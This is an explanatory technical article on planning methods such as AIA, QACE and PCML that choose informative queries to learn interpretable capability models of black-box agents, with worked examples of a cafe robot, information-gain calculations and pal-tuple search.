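# Planning methods for choosing informative queries to assess an agent's policy

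## Assessing an agent by telling it what to do

In query-based assessment, an assessor learns what an artificial agent can do by giving it instructions and recording what happens. The method suits agents that act over many steps, such as household robots or game-playing programs, when the people who depend on them cannot read the software or would not understand it. The assessor uses the results to build a model of the agent that lists the instructions it can carry out, the conditions under which each works, and the changes each causes.

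Trying instructions at random is a slow way to get such a model, and there are too many possible sequences to compare them all. Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues at Arizona State University therefore choose instructions with an automated planner, a program that searches for actions that lead to a goal. Here the goal is a situation in which two rival models of the agent make different predictions. The agent's behavior in that situation shows that at least one of the models is wrong. The group's main systems are the Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA), for agents whose actions each have one fixed outcome; Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE), for agents whose actions can have several outcomes; and Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML, December 2025), which also looks for capabilities that nobody has named in advance.

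### A robot in a cafe

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, introduce QACE using the example of a robot that works in a cafe. The robot carries plates and cans between places such as the counter and the tables, and it accepts three kinds of instruction. *Pick-item* and *place-item* each take a location and an item, and *move* takes a starting location and a destination. A capability is a named thing that one can tell the robot to do, though some papers call it an action.

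A new owner can guess only some of what the robot does from these names. The owner would not know whether the robot will pick up a can from a table across the room or has to be sent there first, or what happens if they ask for a plate while it is already carrying a can. They also would not know how often a pick-up fails, or what state the robot is in after a failure.

The assessor starts with the names of the robot's capabilities, because users need them to instruct the robot. The user supplies a vocabulary of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the world in terms the user understands. The cafe robot needs five: the robot is at a given location, its arm is empty, it has charge, a given item is at a given location, and it is holding a given item. The given location or item can be any in the cafe, so the same vocabulary works whether the cafe has two tables or forty.

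The simulator instead stores each object's position as x, y and z coordinates and its orientation as roll, pitch and yaw. An abstraction function runs a small test on these numbers for each predicate and returns the list of predicates that are true. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, give a test for one block lying on another, which passes when the two have equal x and y coordinates and the upper one has the larger z. The test also passes when a third block sits between the two, and Verma and colleagues accept that a user's vocabulary can be inaccurate. The abstraction also loses detail, so a can near the edge of a table and a can in the middle of it are both just "at the table".

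The assessor can also set a simulator to a chosen state and reset it after a run. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava consider simulator access reasonable to ask of a manufacturer, because developers already test their systems in simulators and such access keeps the internal software private.

The assessor has no access to the robot's internals, including its program code and the conditions and effects of its three capabilities. The robot only has to accept instructions and act on them. It does not need to know the user's vocabulary or have a description of its own behaviour. Verma (2024) concludes in a dissertation summary, *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, that this primitive interface is enough to derive a model that a user can read.

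### The agent's policy, the query policy and the learned model

In planning and machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. An assessment involves two policies and a model, which are easy to confuse.

The agent's own policy is whatever goes on inside the robot when it settles how to move its arm and wheels. Its maker programmed or trained it, and the assessor never sees it. A query policy is a rule that the assessor writes and hands to the robot from outside. It might run: with an empty arm at a table that has something on it, pick that thing up; with something in the arm anywhere but at the dishwasher, drive to the dishwasher. The learned model describes what happens when somebody gives the robot an instruction, and it contains no rule for choosing anything. (In the paper that introduced AIA, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*,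 use "query policy" in another sense, for the assessor's rule for picking the next query from the answers so far.)

The learned model can still reflect the agent's planning, to an extent that depends on how much the instruction leaves the agent to decide. When a robot is told to turn one motor by ten degrees, the result depends on the motor and the load on the arm, so two robots with the same arm would yield the same model even if their planning software were entirely different. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cleaning the kitchen. For that task, the robot has to decide what to wash first, where the pans go and what to do about a dropped plate. A model of that capability gives the conditions under which the kitchen ends up clean and whatever else changes, and both depend on how the robot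 plans.

The 2021 paper by Verma and colleagues makes the same distinction with a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The program's actions are keystrokes, which are the same for a good player and a bad one. Whether the program can defeat the monster Ganon depends on its planning and learning algorithms, so a software update can change its capabilities without changing the available keystrokes. In the group's user studies, people found descriptions of capabilities easier to understand and reason with than the primitive actions.

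Working at this level can make an agent's preferences look like physical constraints. One of the agents that Bramblett and colleagues tested, a planning program that stacks blocks, always put block A on block C when C was clear and on block B otherwise. This preference came from the way the program breaks ties, and nothing about the blocks requires it. Yet it appears in the learned model in the same form as a physical constraint would. The researchers describe telling the two apart as an open problem.

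### Preconditions, effects and probabilities

The group writes its models in a planning language. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, is a standard input notation for planning programs. In *PPDDL1.0*, Younes and Littman (2004) extended it to actions with probabilistic effects and defined the meaning of the extended notation using Markov decision processes, which are planning problems with outcome probabilities and rewards.

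A capability's description has two parts. The precondition lists what must be true before the capability can run. For example, *pick-item* requires that the arm is empty, the robot has charge, the robot is at the location, and the item is there too. The effects list what may become true or false afterwards, and *pick-item* has three possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs.

| Probability | What changes |
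|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot is holding the item, its arm is no longer empty, and the item is no longer at the location |
| 0.2 | The robot loses its charge |
| 0.1 | Nothing |

Anything the description does not mention stays the same, so the other items remain on their tables. An effect can also make the precondition false for the next attempt. After the 0.2 outcome, the can is still on the table and the robot has no charge, so a second attempt cannot succeed until something restores the charge. An owner who knew only that pick-ups work 70 percent of the time would expect to fix most failures by repeating the instruction, but repetition does not fix two thirds of failures.

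Without the three probabilities, the table becomes a non-deterministic description, which lists only the possible outcomes. QACE learns this description before it estimates any probabilities. AIA covers deterministic agents, for which each capability has a single outcome.

To state the assessment task exactly, let *s* be the list of predicates true before an instruction, *c* the capability with its slots filled in, and *s′* the list of predicates true afterwards. The agent's actual behaviour is a set of probabilities T(*s′* | *s*, *c*), and the learned model is a set of probabilities M(*s′* | *s*, *c*). In a fully observable, static environment, the assessor receives the predicates with their tests, the capability names and the agent, and has to make M match T. The correctness proofs for QACE assume that the predicates and capabilities are enough to express T. Guarantees from finite testing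 need strong assumptions of some kind. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* proves that black-box tests cannot in general certify global properties even of Boolean circuits of bounded size.

### Queries and responses

A query is a starting state and instructions for the agent to follow from it. In AIA the instructions are a fixed list, and the response is the number of steps the agent completed and the state it ended in. Suppose the cafe robot's actions were deterministic. The assessor puts it at the red table with a can, an empty arm and a full battery, and instructs it to pick up the can twice. The robot completes one step and stops with the can in its arm. This response rules out every model in which the can stays on the table after a pick-up, and every model in which a robot with a full arm can pick up the same can again.

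A fixed list of instructions works badly when outcomes are random, because an unlucky result from the first instruction may make the second pointless. QACE therefore sends a query policy with a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps and a number of attempts, which Verma and colleagues set to five in their experiments. The response records whether the robot ever reached the stopping condition and lists every step it took as a triple of state before, capability and state after. A PCML query contains only a starting state, a query policy and a number of runs, which was 25 in the reported experiments.

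Repeated runs help distinguish a chance failure from a false precondition. If the robot tries to pick up the can and nothing changes, the action may have had its 0.1-probability outcome or a precondition may have been false, and the resulting state is the same either way. If the preconditions held, five such results in a row would occur about once in 100,000 queries. The repeated runs also give an estimate of each effect's probability, which is the share of executions in which it occurred.

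### Measuring a learned model

A learned model allows a transition if it gives that transition a probability above zero. The model is sound if every transition it allows can really happen, and complete if it allows every transition that can happen. A description of *pick-item* that omits the charge requirement is unsound, because it allows a robot with a flat battery to lift a can. A description that lists only success and no change as outcomes is incomplete, because the battery can also run flat.

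These definitions come from the QACE paper, and other papers use the terms slightly differently. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, apply them to causal relationships. By their definition, a model with a superfluous precondition, such as that the can must be red, is unsound because it contains a relationship that does not exist. Judged by transitions, the same model is incomplete because it excludes pick-ups that the robot does perform. For PCML, Bramblett and colleagues define both properties against the set of transitions observed so far. This guarantee is weaker, because a model can meet it after a handful of observations while leaving out most of what the agent does.

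Neither property depends on getting the probabilities right. A model that gave *pick-item* the outcomes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be perfectly sound and complete. Variational distance fills this gap. It is the average difference between the agent's probabilities and the model's over a set D of test transitions:

distance = (1/|D|) × Σ |T(*s′* | *s*, *c*) − M(*s′* | *s*, *c*)|

A distance of zero means a perfect match. For the mistaken model just described, the three differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is about 0.13 if each outcome appears once in the test set, and 0.17 if the outcomes appear as often as the robot produces them. The second figure is higher because successful pick-ups are the most common outcome and the model's error is largest for them.

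Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, used the measure earlier for learned action models. They chose it because it favours similar distributions and remains well defined when an event occurs to which the model gave probability zero, as often happens with models learned from little data. QACE and PCML compute it over different transitions. QACE draws its test transitions only from the agent, so an outcome that exists only in the model affects the distance indirectly, by taking probability away from real outcomes. PCML also includes transitions generated by the model, so invented outcomes count in full. The distances reported in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

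### Watching and instructing

Many earlier methods learn such models passively, from records of an agent at work. If a delivery robot has only handled blue crates, a model in which crates must be blue fits the record as well as the true model does. And if the record contains only successful actions, it may not show which conditions an action needs to succeed. An assessor with a simulator can test whether colour matters by adding a red crate and telling the robot to deliver it.

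Verma and Srivastava, who use the crate example, note that some passive methods try to correct the fault by deleting every precondition that no action can change. This usually removes a spurious condition on colour, but not if some action can repaint things.

They also compared AIA with FAMA, a passive learner, on standard deterministic planning problems. FAMA sometimes reached a nearly correct model sooner, but its accuracy then fluctuated as more records came in, which made it hard to know when to stop. AIA converged more steadily on the correct model. FAMA received randomly generated records three steps long, the length of AIA's longest query plans. Richer records might well have helped it, though not with the crates unless one crate happened to be a different colour.

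Active experiments are also useful outside assessment. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, a method with which a robot explores to refine a model of its own actions and then plans with that model. An assessor, by contrast, studies someone else's agent from outside and needs a result that the agent's user can read.

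## Scoring queries by information gain, and why listing them all fails

An assessor choosing queries for an agent needs a way to compare them. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had a standard way to compare experiments, which is to calculate how much each one would reduce their uncertainty on average and run the one with the largest reduction. Computing this score for every query takes too long for all but the smallest agents. But when there are only two models to distinguish, a planner can often find a query with the highest possible score without scoring the others.

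### Expected information gain

The score measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If an assessor gives the candidate models probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits. It is zero when one model is certain and one bit when two are equally likely, and each doubling of the number of equally likely models adds a bit.

An answer changes the probabilities. Models that predicted it become more likely, and models that ruled it out drop to zero. The expected information gain of a query *q* is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

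gain(*q*) = H(models) − Σ P(*y*) × H(models after answer *y*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and P(*y*) is the average of the probabilities that the candidate models give to *y*. The assessor can therefore compute the gain before sending the query.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Shannon's work and used it to design experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) restates Lindley's rule as running the experiment with the greatest expected gain and continuing until the total gain reaches an amount fixed in advance. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the measure as still widely used.

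In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) studied scores of this kind for learning programs that choose their own data. MacKay warned that the scores all assume a correct set of hypotheses, "which may prove to be their main weakness". Suppose the cafe robot drops wet plates and the user's vocabulary has no predicate for wetness. Every candidate model is then wrong, and a high-scoring query is only expected to help choose among wrong models.

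### One query and three models

Suppose the assessor knows everything about *pick-item* except how it depends on the robot's arm. Three models remain: the arm must be empty, the arm must be full, or the arm makes no difference. If they are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Assume for now that a pick-up always works when its preconditions hold.

The assessor puts the robot, with its arm empty, beside a can and tells it to pick up the can. Two of the models predict success, and the "must be full" model predicts that nothing will happen. Success has probability 2/3 and would leave two equally likely models, or one bit of uncertainty. Failure has probability 1/3 and would leave a single model. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so the query's expected gain is 0.92 bits.

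The same number comes out of a different calculation, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Houlsby and colleagues:

gain(*q*) = H(answer) − average over models of H(answer according to that model)

In the example, each model makes a definite prediction, so the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of a two-thirds to one-third split, again 0.92 bits. This form of the formula shows that a query is good when the assessor is unsure of the answer but each model predicts one confidently.

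With the three outcome probabilities given earlier for *pick-item*, randomness lowers the expected gain of one run to 0.66 bits, because a result of no change no longer proves that a precondition was false. Five runs from the same starting state bring the expected gain back to almost exactly 0.92 bits.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that the gain is an average, and a particular answer can leave the assessor less certain than before. For example, an assessor who gave the "must be full" model a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05 would start with 0.57 bits of uncertainty. A successful pick-up would rule out the "must be full" model and leave the other two equally likely, raising the uncertainty to 1 bit.

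### Asking the highest-scoring query each time

Lindley's rule is greedy because it selects the best next query without accounting for how that choice affects later ones. When answers are deterministic and each query has two possible answers, the query that splits the probability most evenly has the highest gain. Computer scientists call this strategy generalized binary search. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, treat it as equivalent to greedy information gain in the noise-free case.

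When a query has more than two possible answers, the rules can rank queries differently. A query that splits the probability into two halves eliminates half of it on average and gives one bit of information. A query that splits it into parts of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent eliminates slightly less on average, 48 percent, but gives 1.36 bits. AIA's queries can have more than two answers, since each answer contains the number of completed steps and the whole final state.

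In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta (2004) proved a bound on the even-splitting strategy for yes-or-no queries without noise. If the best strategy averages *Q* queries, the even-splitting strategy averages at most 4*Q* × ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For *N* equally likely hypotheses, this bound is 4*Q* × ln *N*.

In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) reached a similar result from a property that holds for many other problems. The probability that a query is expected to eliminate never grows as other answers come in, so a greedy assessor loses little by taking the best query now. Their proof gives a squared logarithm, (ln(1/*p*) + 1)², which is weaker than Dasgupta's bound but easier to extend, for example to queries with different costs. They had first claimed a single logarithm for the general problem, but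 other researchers found an error in that proof. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) later proved that a single logarithm is correct up to a constant, which *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) gives as four.

These guarantees are loose for large sets of models. With 282 million equally likely models, Dasgupta's factor is about 78, so if an ideal strategy took 30 queries, the greedy one could take more than 2,000 and still be within the bound. The greedy strategy may do far better in practice, but Dasgupta also constructed cases in which it does badly. For example, the hypotheses may form clusters that can each be searched with a few queries. The best plan would be to find the right cluster first, but a greedy assessor passes over the queries that do this because they eliminate few hypotheses at the start. The gap between the greedy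 and best strategies can be very large when some hypotheses are much less likely than others. In one family of examples, the best strategy needs fewer than three queries on average, while the greedy one needs at least *n*/2, where *n* can be arbitrarily large.

Golovin, Krause and Ray note that getting within less than a logarithmic factor of the optimum is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to guarantee much better. Sometimes the choice of query makes no difference, as in Dasgupta's example, where each hypothesis picks out a fixed number of items from a larger collection. If a robot refuses exactly two items out of a hundred, and any two are equally likely, the assessor can only go through the items until both turn up.

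### Noisy answers

The proofs above assume that each hypothesis fixes the answer to every query. To allow for answers that depend on chance, Golovin and colleagues replace each hypothesis with a group of deterministic variants, one for each way those answers could turn out. The assessor then only needs to find the group that contains the true variant.

Choosing queries that split the variants evenly can fail badly at this task. In one example, *n* variants are equally likely, and all are in one group except the last, which is in a group of its own. Query number *i* has the answer "yes" only if variant *i* is true. Asking about the last variant immediately reveals which group is correct. But every query eliminates the same number of variants on average, so the strategy may ask about the others first and take about *n*/2 queries.

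Measuring entropy over the groups solves this example, but Golovin and colleagues found others in which greedy information gain needs on the order of *n*/log *n* times as many queries as the optimum. This happens when queries reveal little separately but a lot together. Their method, EC², links every pair of variants that belong to different groups and weights each link by the product of the two variants' probabilities. A query cuts a link by eliminating at least one of its variants, and EC² chooses the query with the highest expected weight of cut links. Unlike information gain, this score has the diminishing returns that the greedy proofs need, which gives EC² a logarithmic guarantee. In experiments on rival economic theories of how people decide under uncertainty, a faster approximation of EC² usually did better than information gain.

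Greedy information gain still works well under some kinds of noise. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that it comes close to the maximum when the possible outcomes remain sufficiently separable despite the noise, and gives examples where it picks uninformative tests when they don't. The proof covers persistent noise, which repeating a test does not remove. In a simulator, each rerun draws fresh random outcomes, so repetition can bring the problem close to the noise-free case, but distinguishing a 70 percent success rate from a 65 percent one would take hundreds of runs.

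### Counting the models and the queries

A greedy assessor also has to find the highest-scoring query, and the guarantees do not cover the computation this takes. The AIA paper illustrates the size of the problem with an agent much simpler than the cafe robot. This agent has two actions and five propositions, which are predicates with their slots filled in, such as "the can is on the red table".

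An action's precondition may require a proposition to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. Its effect may make the proposition true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the effect only repeats what the precondition requires. With seven combinations left for each of the ten pairs of action and proposition, there are 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 possible models, which Verma and colleagues round to 10⁸.

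There are far fewer queries than models at first. Five propositions allow 32 starting states, and two actions allow 14 plans of up to three steps (two of one step, four of two and eight of three), which makes 448 queries. Scoring them all directly requires simulating each model's answer to each query, about 1.27 × 10¹¹ answers in total. At a million answers a second, choosing the first query takes 35 hours. Later rounds take less time because the agent's answers eliminate models.

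A well-written program could avoid much of this work. The outcome of a single instruction depends only on the description of that action, so the 282 million models fall into at most 7⁵ = 16,807 groups, with all models in a group predicting the same answer. But the numbers of models and queries still grow just as quickly. With three actions and ten propositions, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ models and 39,936 queries of up to three steps.

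There are far more query policies than fixed plans, because a policy specifies an instruction for every state. With two actions and 32 states, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies. Many of them amount to the same query because they differ only in states the agent cannot reach from the chosen start. Still, three actions and ten propositions (1,024 states) give 3¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 489 digits.

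Both papers use this growth to argue for planning. In the AIA paper, Verma and colleagues compare the task with active learning, which studies which data points a learning program should ask someone to label. An active learner chooses from a set of data points, whereas an assessor chooses from all possible plans, and they conclude that the usual ways of evaluating information gain are infeasible. They add that their own method could use such scores wherever they are available. The QACE paper makes the same argument about policies, stating that the number of possible queries is exponential in the state space, so "naïve approaches for enumerating and selecting useful queries" by information gain will not work.

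The argument against listing every query is sound, but it does not show how well an assessor would do by estimating information gain from a sample of models and queries, an approach with its own drawbacks. The QACE experiments do not show this either, because they compared QACE only with GLIB, which explores by setting an agent randomly sampled goals and does not compute information gain.

### With two models, a distinguishing query scores a full bit

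AIA and QACE use a yes-or-no test instead of a numerical score. A query passes, and is called a distinguishing query, if two candidate models predict incompatible answers to it. For two models, this test is closely related to information gain, though it looks much cruder.

Suppose that models A and B are equally likely, and that they give the possible answers the probabilities *P* and *Q*. The assessor's own forecast is the average of the two, so the second formula for the gain becomes

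gain = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (H(*P*) + H(*Q*))/2

This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Sason (2015) uses twice this quantity, called the capacitory discrimination, in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences*.

If each answer is possible under only one of the two models, any answer identifies the right one. When the models are equally likely, this reduces the uncertainty from one bit to zero, which is the most any query can do. A distinguishing query is therefore the best possible query for choosing between two models. This is also true when the models are not equally likely. If A had a probability of 0.9, the initial uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits, and the same query would remove all of it.

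When the predictions overlap, the gain depends on how much. A simple measure of the difference is total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)| over all answers. It is zero for identical predictions and one for predictions that cannot coincide. (The variational distance used to grade learned models is a different calculation.) The gain always satisfies

1 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ gain ≤ TV

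where h(*r*) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities *r* and 1 − *r*.

To see why, let *r* be the probability of model A after some answer. That answer gives 1 − h(*r*) bits of information. Let *t* = |2*r* − 1|, which is zero if the answer leaves the two models equally likely and one if it identifies the model with certainty. The average of *t* over the answers is exactly TV. The information from an answer is 1 − h((1 − *t*)/2), a convex curve that rises from zero at *t* = 0 to one at *t* = 1. The curve lies below the straight line between its ends, which gives the upper limit. Its average is at least its value at the average *t*, which gives the lower limit. Sason proves that the lower limit is exact, and *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) derives the classical upper limit as part of a more general result.

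| Total variation distance | Smallest possible gain (bits) | Largest possible gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two queries, each with a distance of 0.6, show how the limits arise. In the first, model A predicts that a pick-up succeeds 80 percent of the time and model B predicts that it succeeds 20 percent of the time. Either outcome leaves the assessor 80 percent sure of one model, a gain of 0.28 bits. In the second, both models predict no change 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, A predicts a can in the gripper and B predicts a can on the floor. The assessor learns which model is right in 60 percent of runs and learns nothing in the others, so the average gain is 0.6 bits.

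A larger distance therefore does not always mean more information. A query with a distance of 0.4 can yield 0.4 bits, which is more than the first of these queries yields with a distance of 0.6. This matters for PCML because its search for queries uses total variation as the reward.

Chance can also keep a query from yielding a full bit. When only the "must be empty" and "must be full" models are left, the earlier empty-armed pick-up can result in no change under both, with probability 0.1 under the first and with certainty under the second. The distance between the models is therefore 0.9. A single run yields 0.76 bits, and five runs yield 0.9999.

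With more than two models, distinguishing queries are no longer all equally informative. Suppose eight models are equally likely, and the assessor asks a planner to separate the first from the second. One query splits the models into two groups of four and gives one bit. Another separates the first model from the other seven and gives 0.54 bits. Both meet the planner's goal, which doesn't favour the more informative query. EC² also counts separated pairs, but it adds up all of them before choosing, so unlike a planner working on one pair, it has to consider the whole set of models.

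Yes-or-no queries that always halved the small agent's set of 282 million models would find the right one in about 28 steps, while queries that eliminated one model each would take about 141 million on average. A method that compares models in pairs is practical only if rejecting one model also rejects a great many others.

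## Breaking the unknown model into small choices

AIA and QACE build a model one entry at a time and never list the complete models. Each entry has three possible settings, and the planner only has to separate two models that differ in that entry. Rejecting a setting also rejects every complete model that contains it, so fewer than a hundred queries can be enough to search hundreds of billions of models.

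### Pal tuples

In the AIA paper, Verma and colleagues call such an entry a pal tuple, short for predicate, action, and location. The location is either the action's precondition or its effect. For example, one of the cafe robot's pal tuples concerns whether "the robot has charge" belongs in the precondition of *pick-item*.

| Setting | In a precondition | In an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (+) | The predicate must be true | The action makes it true |
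| Negative (−) | The predicate must be false | The action makes it false |
| Absent (∅) | The predicate makes no difference | The action leaves it unchanged |

The three models in the earlier example, which differed in how *pick-item* depends on the robot's arm, were the three settings of one pal tuple.

The cafe robot has 28 pal tuples. *Pick-item* takes a location and an item, so all five predicates can apply to it, and each can appear in the precondition or the effect. That gives ten tuples, and *place-item* has ten more. *Move* takes two locations and no item. Four predicates can apply to it: the robot is at the starting location, it is at the destination, its arm is empty, and it has charge. That gives eight tuples. The total stays at 28 however many tables the cafe has, because the tuples refer to an action's slots, not to particular objects.

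Actions with more slots have more tuples. In one of the AIA paper's examples, a *load-truck* action has three slots and the predicate "at" has two, so there are nine ways to fill the predicate's slots from the action's, or six if no action slot can be used twice.

### Settling one tuple at a time

AIA begins with an empty model, in which every tuple is undecided. It picks a tuple, makes three copies of the model, each with a different setting for that tuple, and compares the copies in pairs. For each pair, a planner looks for a query that distinguishes the two copies. AIA sends the query to the agent and discards any copy that the response contradicts. It then picks another tuple and makes three copies of each remaining model. The order of the tuples affects the number of queries but not the correctness of the result.

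An abstract model is a model with undecided tuples. It predicts only part of what will happen, so AIA cannot require its prediction to match the agent's response exactly. When the agent completes the whole plan, AIA keeps an abstract model if the model also predicted completion and everything it predicted to be true is true in the agent's final state. That state may contain other facts that the model does not cover yet.

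The two copies in a pair match until the agent reaches the action on which they differ, so the plan that separates them always ends with that action.

### Why one rejection removes so many models

A wrong setting stays wrong however AIA fills in the other tuples. Rejecting an abstract model therefore rejects everything that AIA could have built from it: three models one level down, where one more tuple has a setting, nine models two levels down, and 3ᵏ models *k* levels down. After AIA gives the cafe robot's first tuple a setting, 27 are still undecided, so the first rejection removes 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, of the 23 trillion complete models. (Leaving out redundant models, as in the earlier count for the small agent, gives about 680 billion.)

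Verma and colleagues arrange the abstract models in a lattice. The empty model is at the top, each step down adds a tuple, and the complete models are at the bottom. The cafe robot's lattice has 2²⁸ nodes, or about 268 million, one for each set of tuples that could have settings. AIA follows a single path of 28 steps through it and never builds the rest.

This is why the number of queries grows with the number of predicates times the number of actions. With *P* predicates and *A* actions, there are 2 × *P* × *A* tuples, and each tuple requires at most three comparisons if one model survives every round. The small agent with two actions and five propositions has 282 million possible models but only 20 tuples, so 60 comparisons are enough. With three actions and ten propositions, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ models, but 180 comparisons are enough. Each additional predicate-action pair multiplies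 the number of models by seven but adds only two tuples.

### Does the robot need charge to move?

QACE uses the same loop but keeps only one partly learned model. Verma and colleagues illustrate it with a capability called *move-vehicle*, which works only if the robot has charge and is at the starting location. QACE has not yet learned either condition.

QACE first needs a state in which *move-vehicle* works. In any such state, the robot has charge and is in the right place, although QACE has not yet learned that these conditions matter. QACE then considers three models of how the capability depends on charge.

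| | Charge required | Charge must be absent | Charge irrelevant | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot has charge | Moves | Stays | Moves | Moves |
| Robot has no charge | Stays | Moves | Moves | Stays |

QACE first compares the model in which charge is required with the model in which charge must be absent. It runs the capability in the working state. The robot moves, so QACE rejects the model in which charge must be absent. The other two models both predicted this result, so repeating the query would not distinguish them. The planner therefore looks for a state in which the robot has no charge. The robot doesn't move there, which contradicts the model in which charge is irrelevant. QACE adds charge to the precondition and next considers the robot's location, using three new models that all require charge.

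The result from the state without charge is useful only because the robot was still at the starting location. If it had been somewhere else, it would not have moved whether or not it needed charge, and QACE could have added a false precondition. Starting from a state where the capability works and changing one thing at a time avoids this mistake.

### When the agent cannot carry out a query

The assessor may not have such a state yet. In an AIA example, a delivery agent can load a package only if the package is where the truck is. AIA tests the effects of loading before it has accounted for the package's location, so it sends a query with the truck in place but not the package. The agent fails to load anything, which gives no information about the effects of loading, so AIA cannot reject either model.

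AIA then searches its pool of starting states for one in which the action works and everything true at the point of failure is also true. Because the action works there, no predicate that is false in that state can be a positive precondition. AIA tests the predicates that differ between the two states one at a time, settles the tuples for the action's precondition, and takes them off its list. The failed query therefore changes the order in which AIA settles the tuples.

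QACE instead chooses a new starting state and generates a new query. It collects states in advance by exploring the simulator with the capabilities it has already learned, running each one only where its preconditions hold. If this exploration doesn't reach a state where the new capability works, QACE has to search at random, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

*Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, 2011) describes the same difficulty and compares it to guessing a password. If an action needs each of 20 predicates to have a particular value, it works in only one of about a million combinations, and each failure rules out just one of them. Once the assessor knows the combination that works, it can find the whole precondition with 20 more runs, changing one predicate in each. The number of queries AIA needs therefore grows modestly only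 if it has, for every action, a state in which that action works.

In the AIA experiments, Verma and colleagues collected a pool of at most 60 states for each planning problem by letting the agent wander at random. One of their simulated agents is an exception to their statement that AIA never needed as many queries as their bound suggests. It had two actions and ten predicates, which makes 40 tuples, and AIA used 252 queries on average. They give no reason, but extra tests after failed queries are one possible cause.

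### Models that no query can separate

Sometimes no query distinguishes two models. Suppose one model of *move* requires the robot to be at the starting location, and another also requires it not to be at the destination. A robot is never in two places at once, so the extra condition holds whenever the first one does, and the two models make the same prediction in every state that can occur.

AIA keeps both models in such cases and treats them as functionally equivalent, so its final result is a set of models. A user can predict the agent with any of them, but may get a different explanation from each for why an instruction failed.

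Equivalence in this sense depends on the starting states in the pool. If the planner finds no separating query from any of 60 states, one may still exist from a state the agent never visited. Unresolved pairs also make later rounds require more computation, because AIA has to test each remaining tuple on every surviving model. Ten tuples with two surviving settings each could leave 1,024 models.

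### What the correctness theorem guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that AIA always terminates and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true model. The proof starts from the empty model, which contains no mistakes because it specifies nothing. If a model has no mistakes so far and the agent completes a query, any copy that AIA discards must have the wrong setting for the new tuple. Filling in the remaining tuples could not correct that setting, so AIA never discards a correct model. AIA terminates because the number of tuples is finite and each round settles at least one, either by discarding a copy or by working out preconditions after a failed query.

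The theorem assumes that each action has one outcome and that the user's predicates are enough to describe the agent. It also assumes that the simulator and the predicate tests give accurate results, and that after a query fails, AIA can find a state in which an action works.

A precondition also has to be a list of requirements that must all hold. Suppose a robot can pick things up if it is charged or plugged in. If an assessor starts with both true and removes one at a time, the robot can still pick things up each time, so the assessor will conclude that neither matters. The learned model then predicts that an unplugged robot with a flat battery can pick things up. If the assessor instead starts with a charged robot that is not plugged in, the same procedure makes charge look essential.

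Discarding models permanently is risky when observations contain errors, because one bad reading can eliminate the true model. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* avoids this with OHCAM, a method a robot uses to refine a model of its own actions. OHCAM also splits a model into small parts, with one set of hypotheses for each action's precondition and one for each possible effect. But a wrong prediction only multiplies a hypothesis's probability by a number ε between zero and one. With ε = 0.1, a true hypothesis contradicted by one faulty observation is still a thousand times as likely as an equally simple false hypothesis with four wrong predictions. The drawback is that OHCAM never rules out a hypothesis completely, so it cannot remove whole branches with certainty, as AIA can.

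### An earlier learner that planned its own experiments

The password comparison comes from a paper that also introduced planned exploration (PLEX), a precursor of AIA and QACE. A PLEX learner explores a deterministic world by designing its own experiments. It keeps a single model that is deliberately too general, containing every transition the learner has not yet ruled out, rather than comparing pairs of candidates. Where the learner is undecided, this model gives two or more next states for the same action, although the real action has only one.

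The learner uses a planner to find a route to a state where this happens. If a step has a different result than planned, the learner corrects the model. If it reaches the state, it performs the undecided action and deletes the prediction that proved wrong. Both cases make the model more specific.

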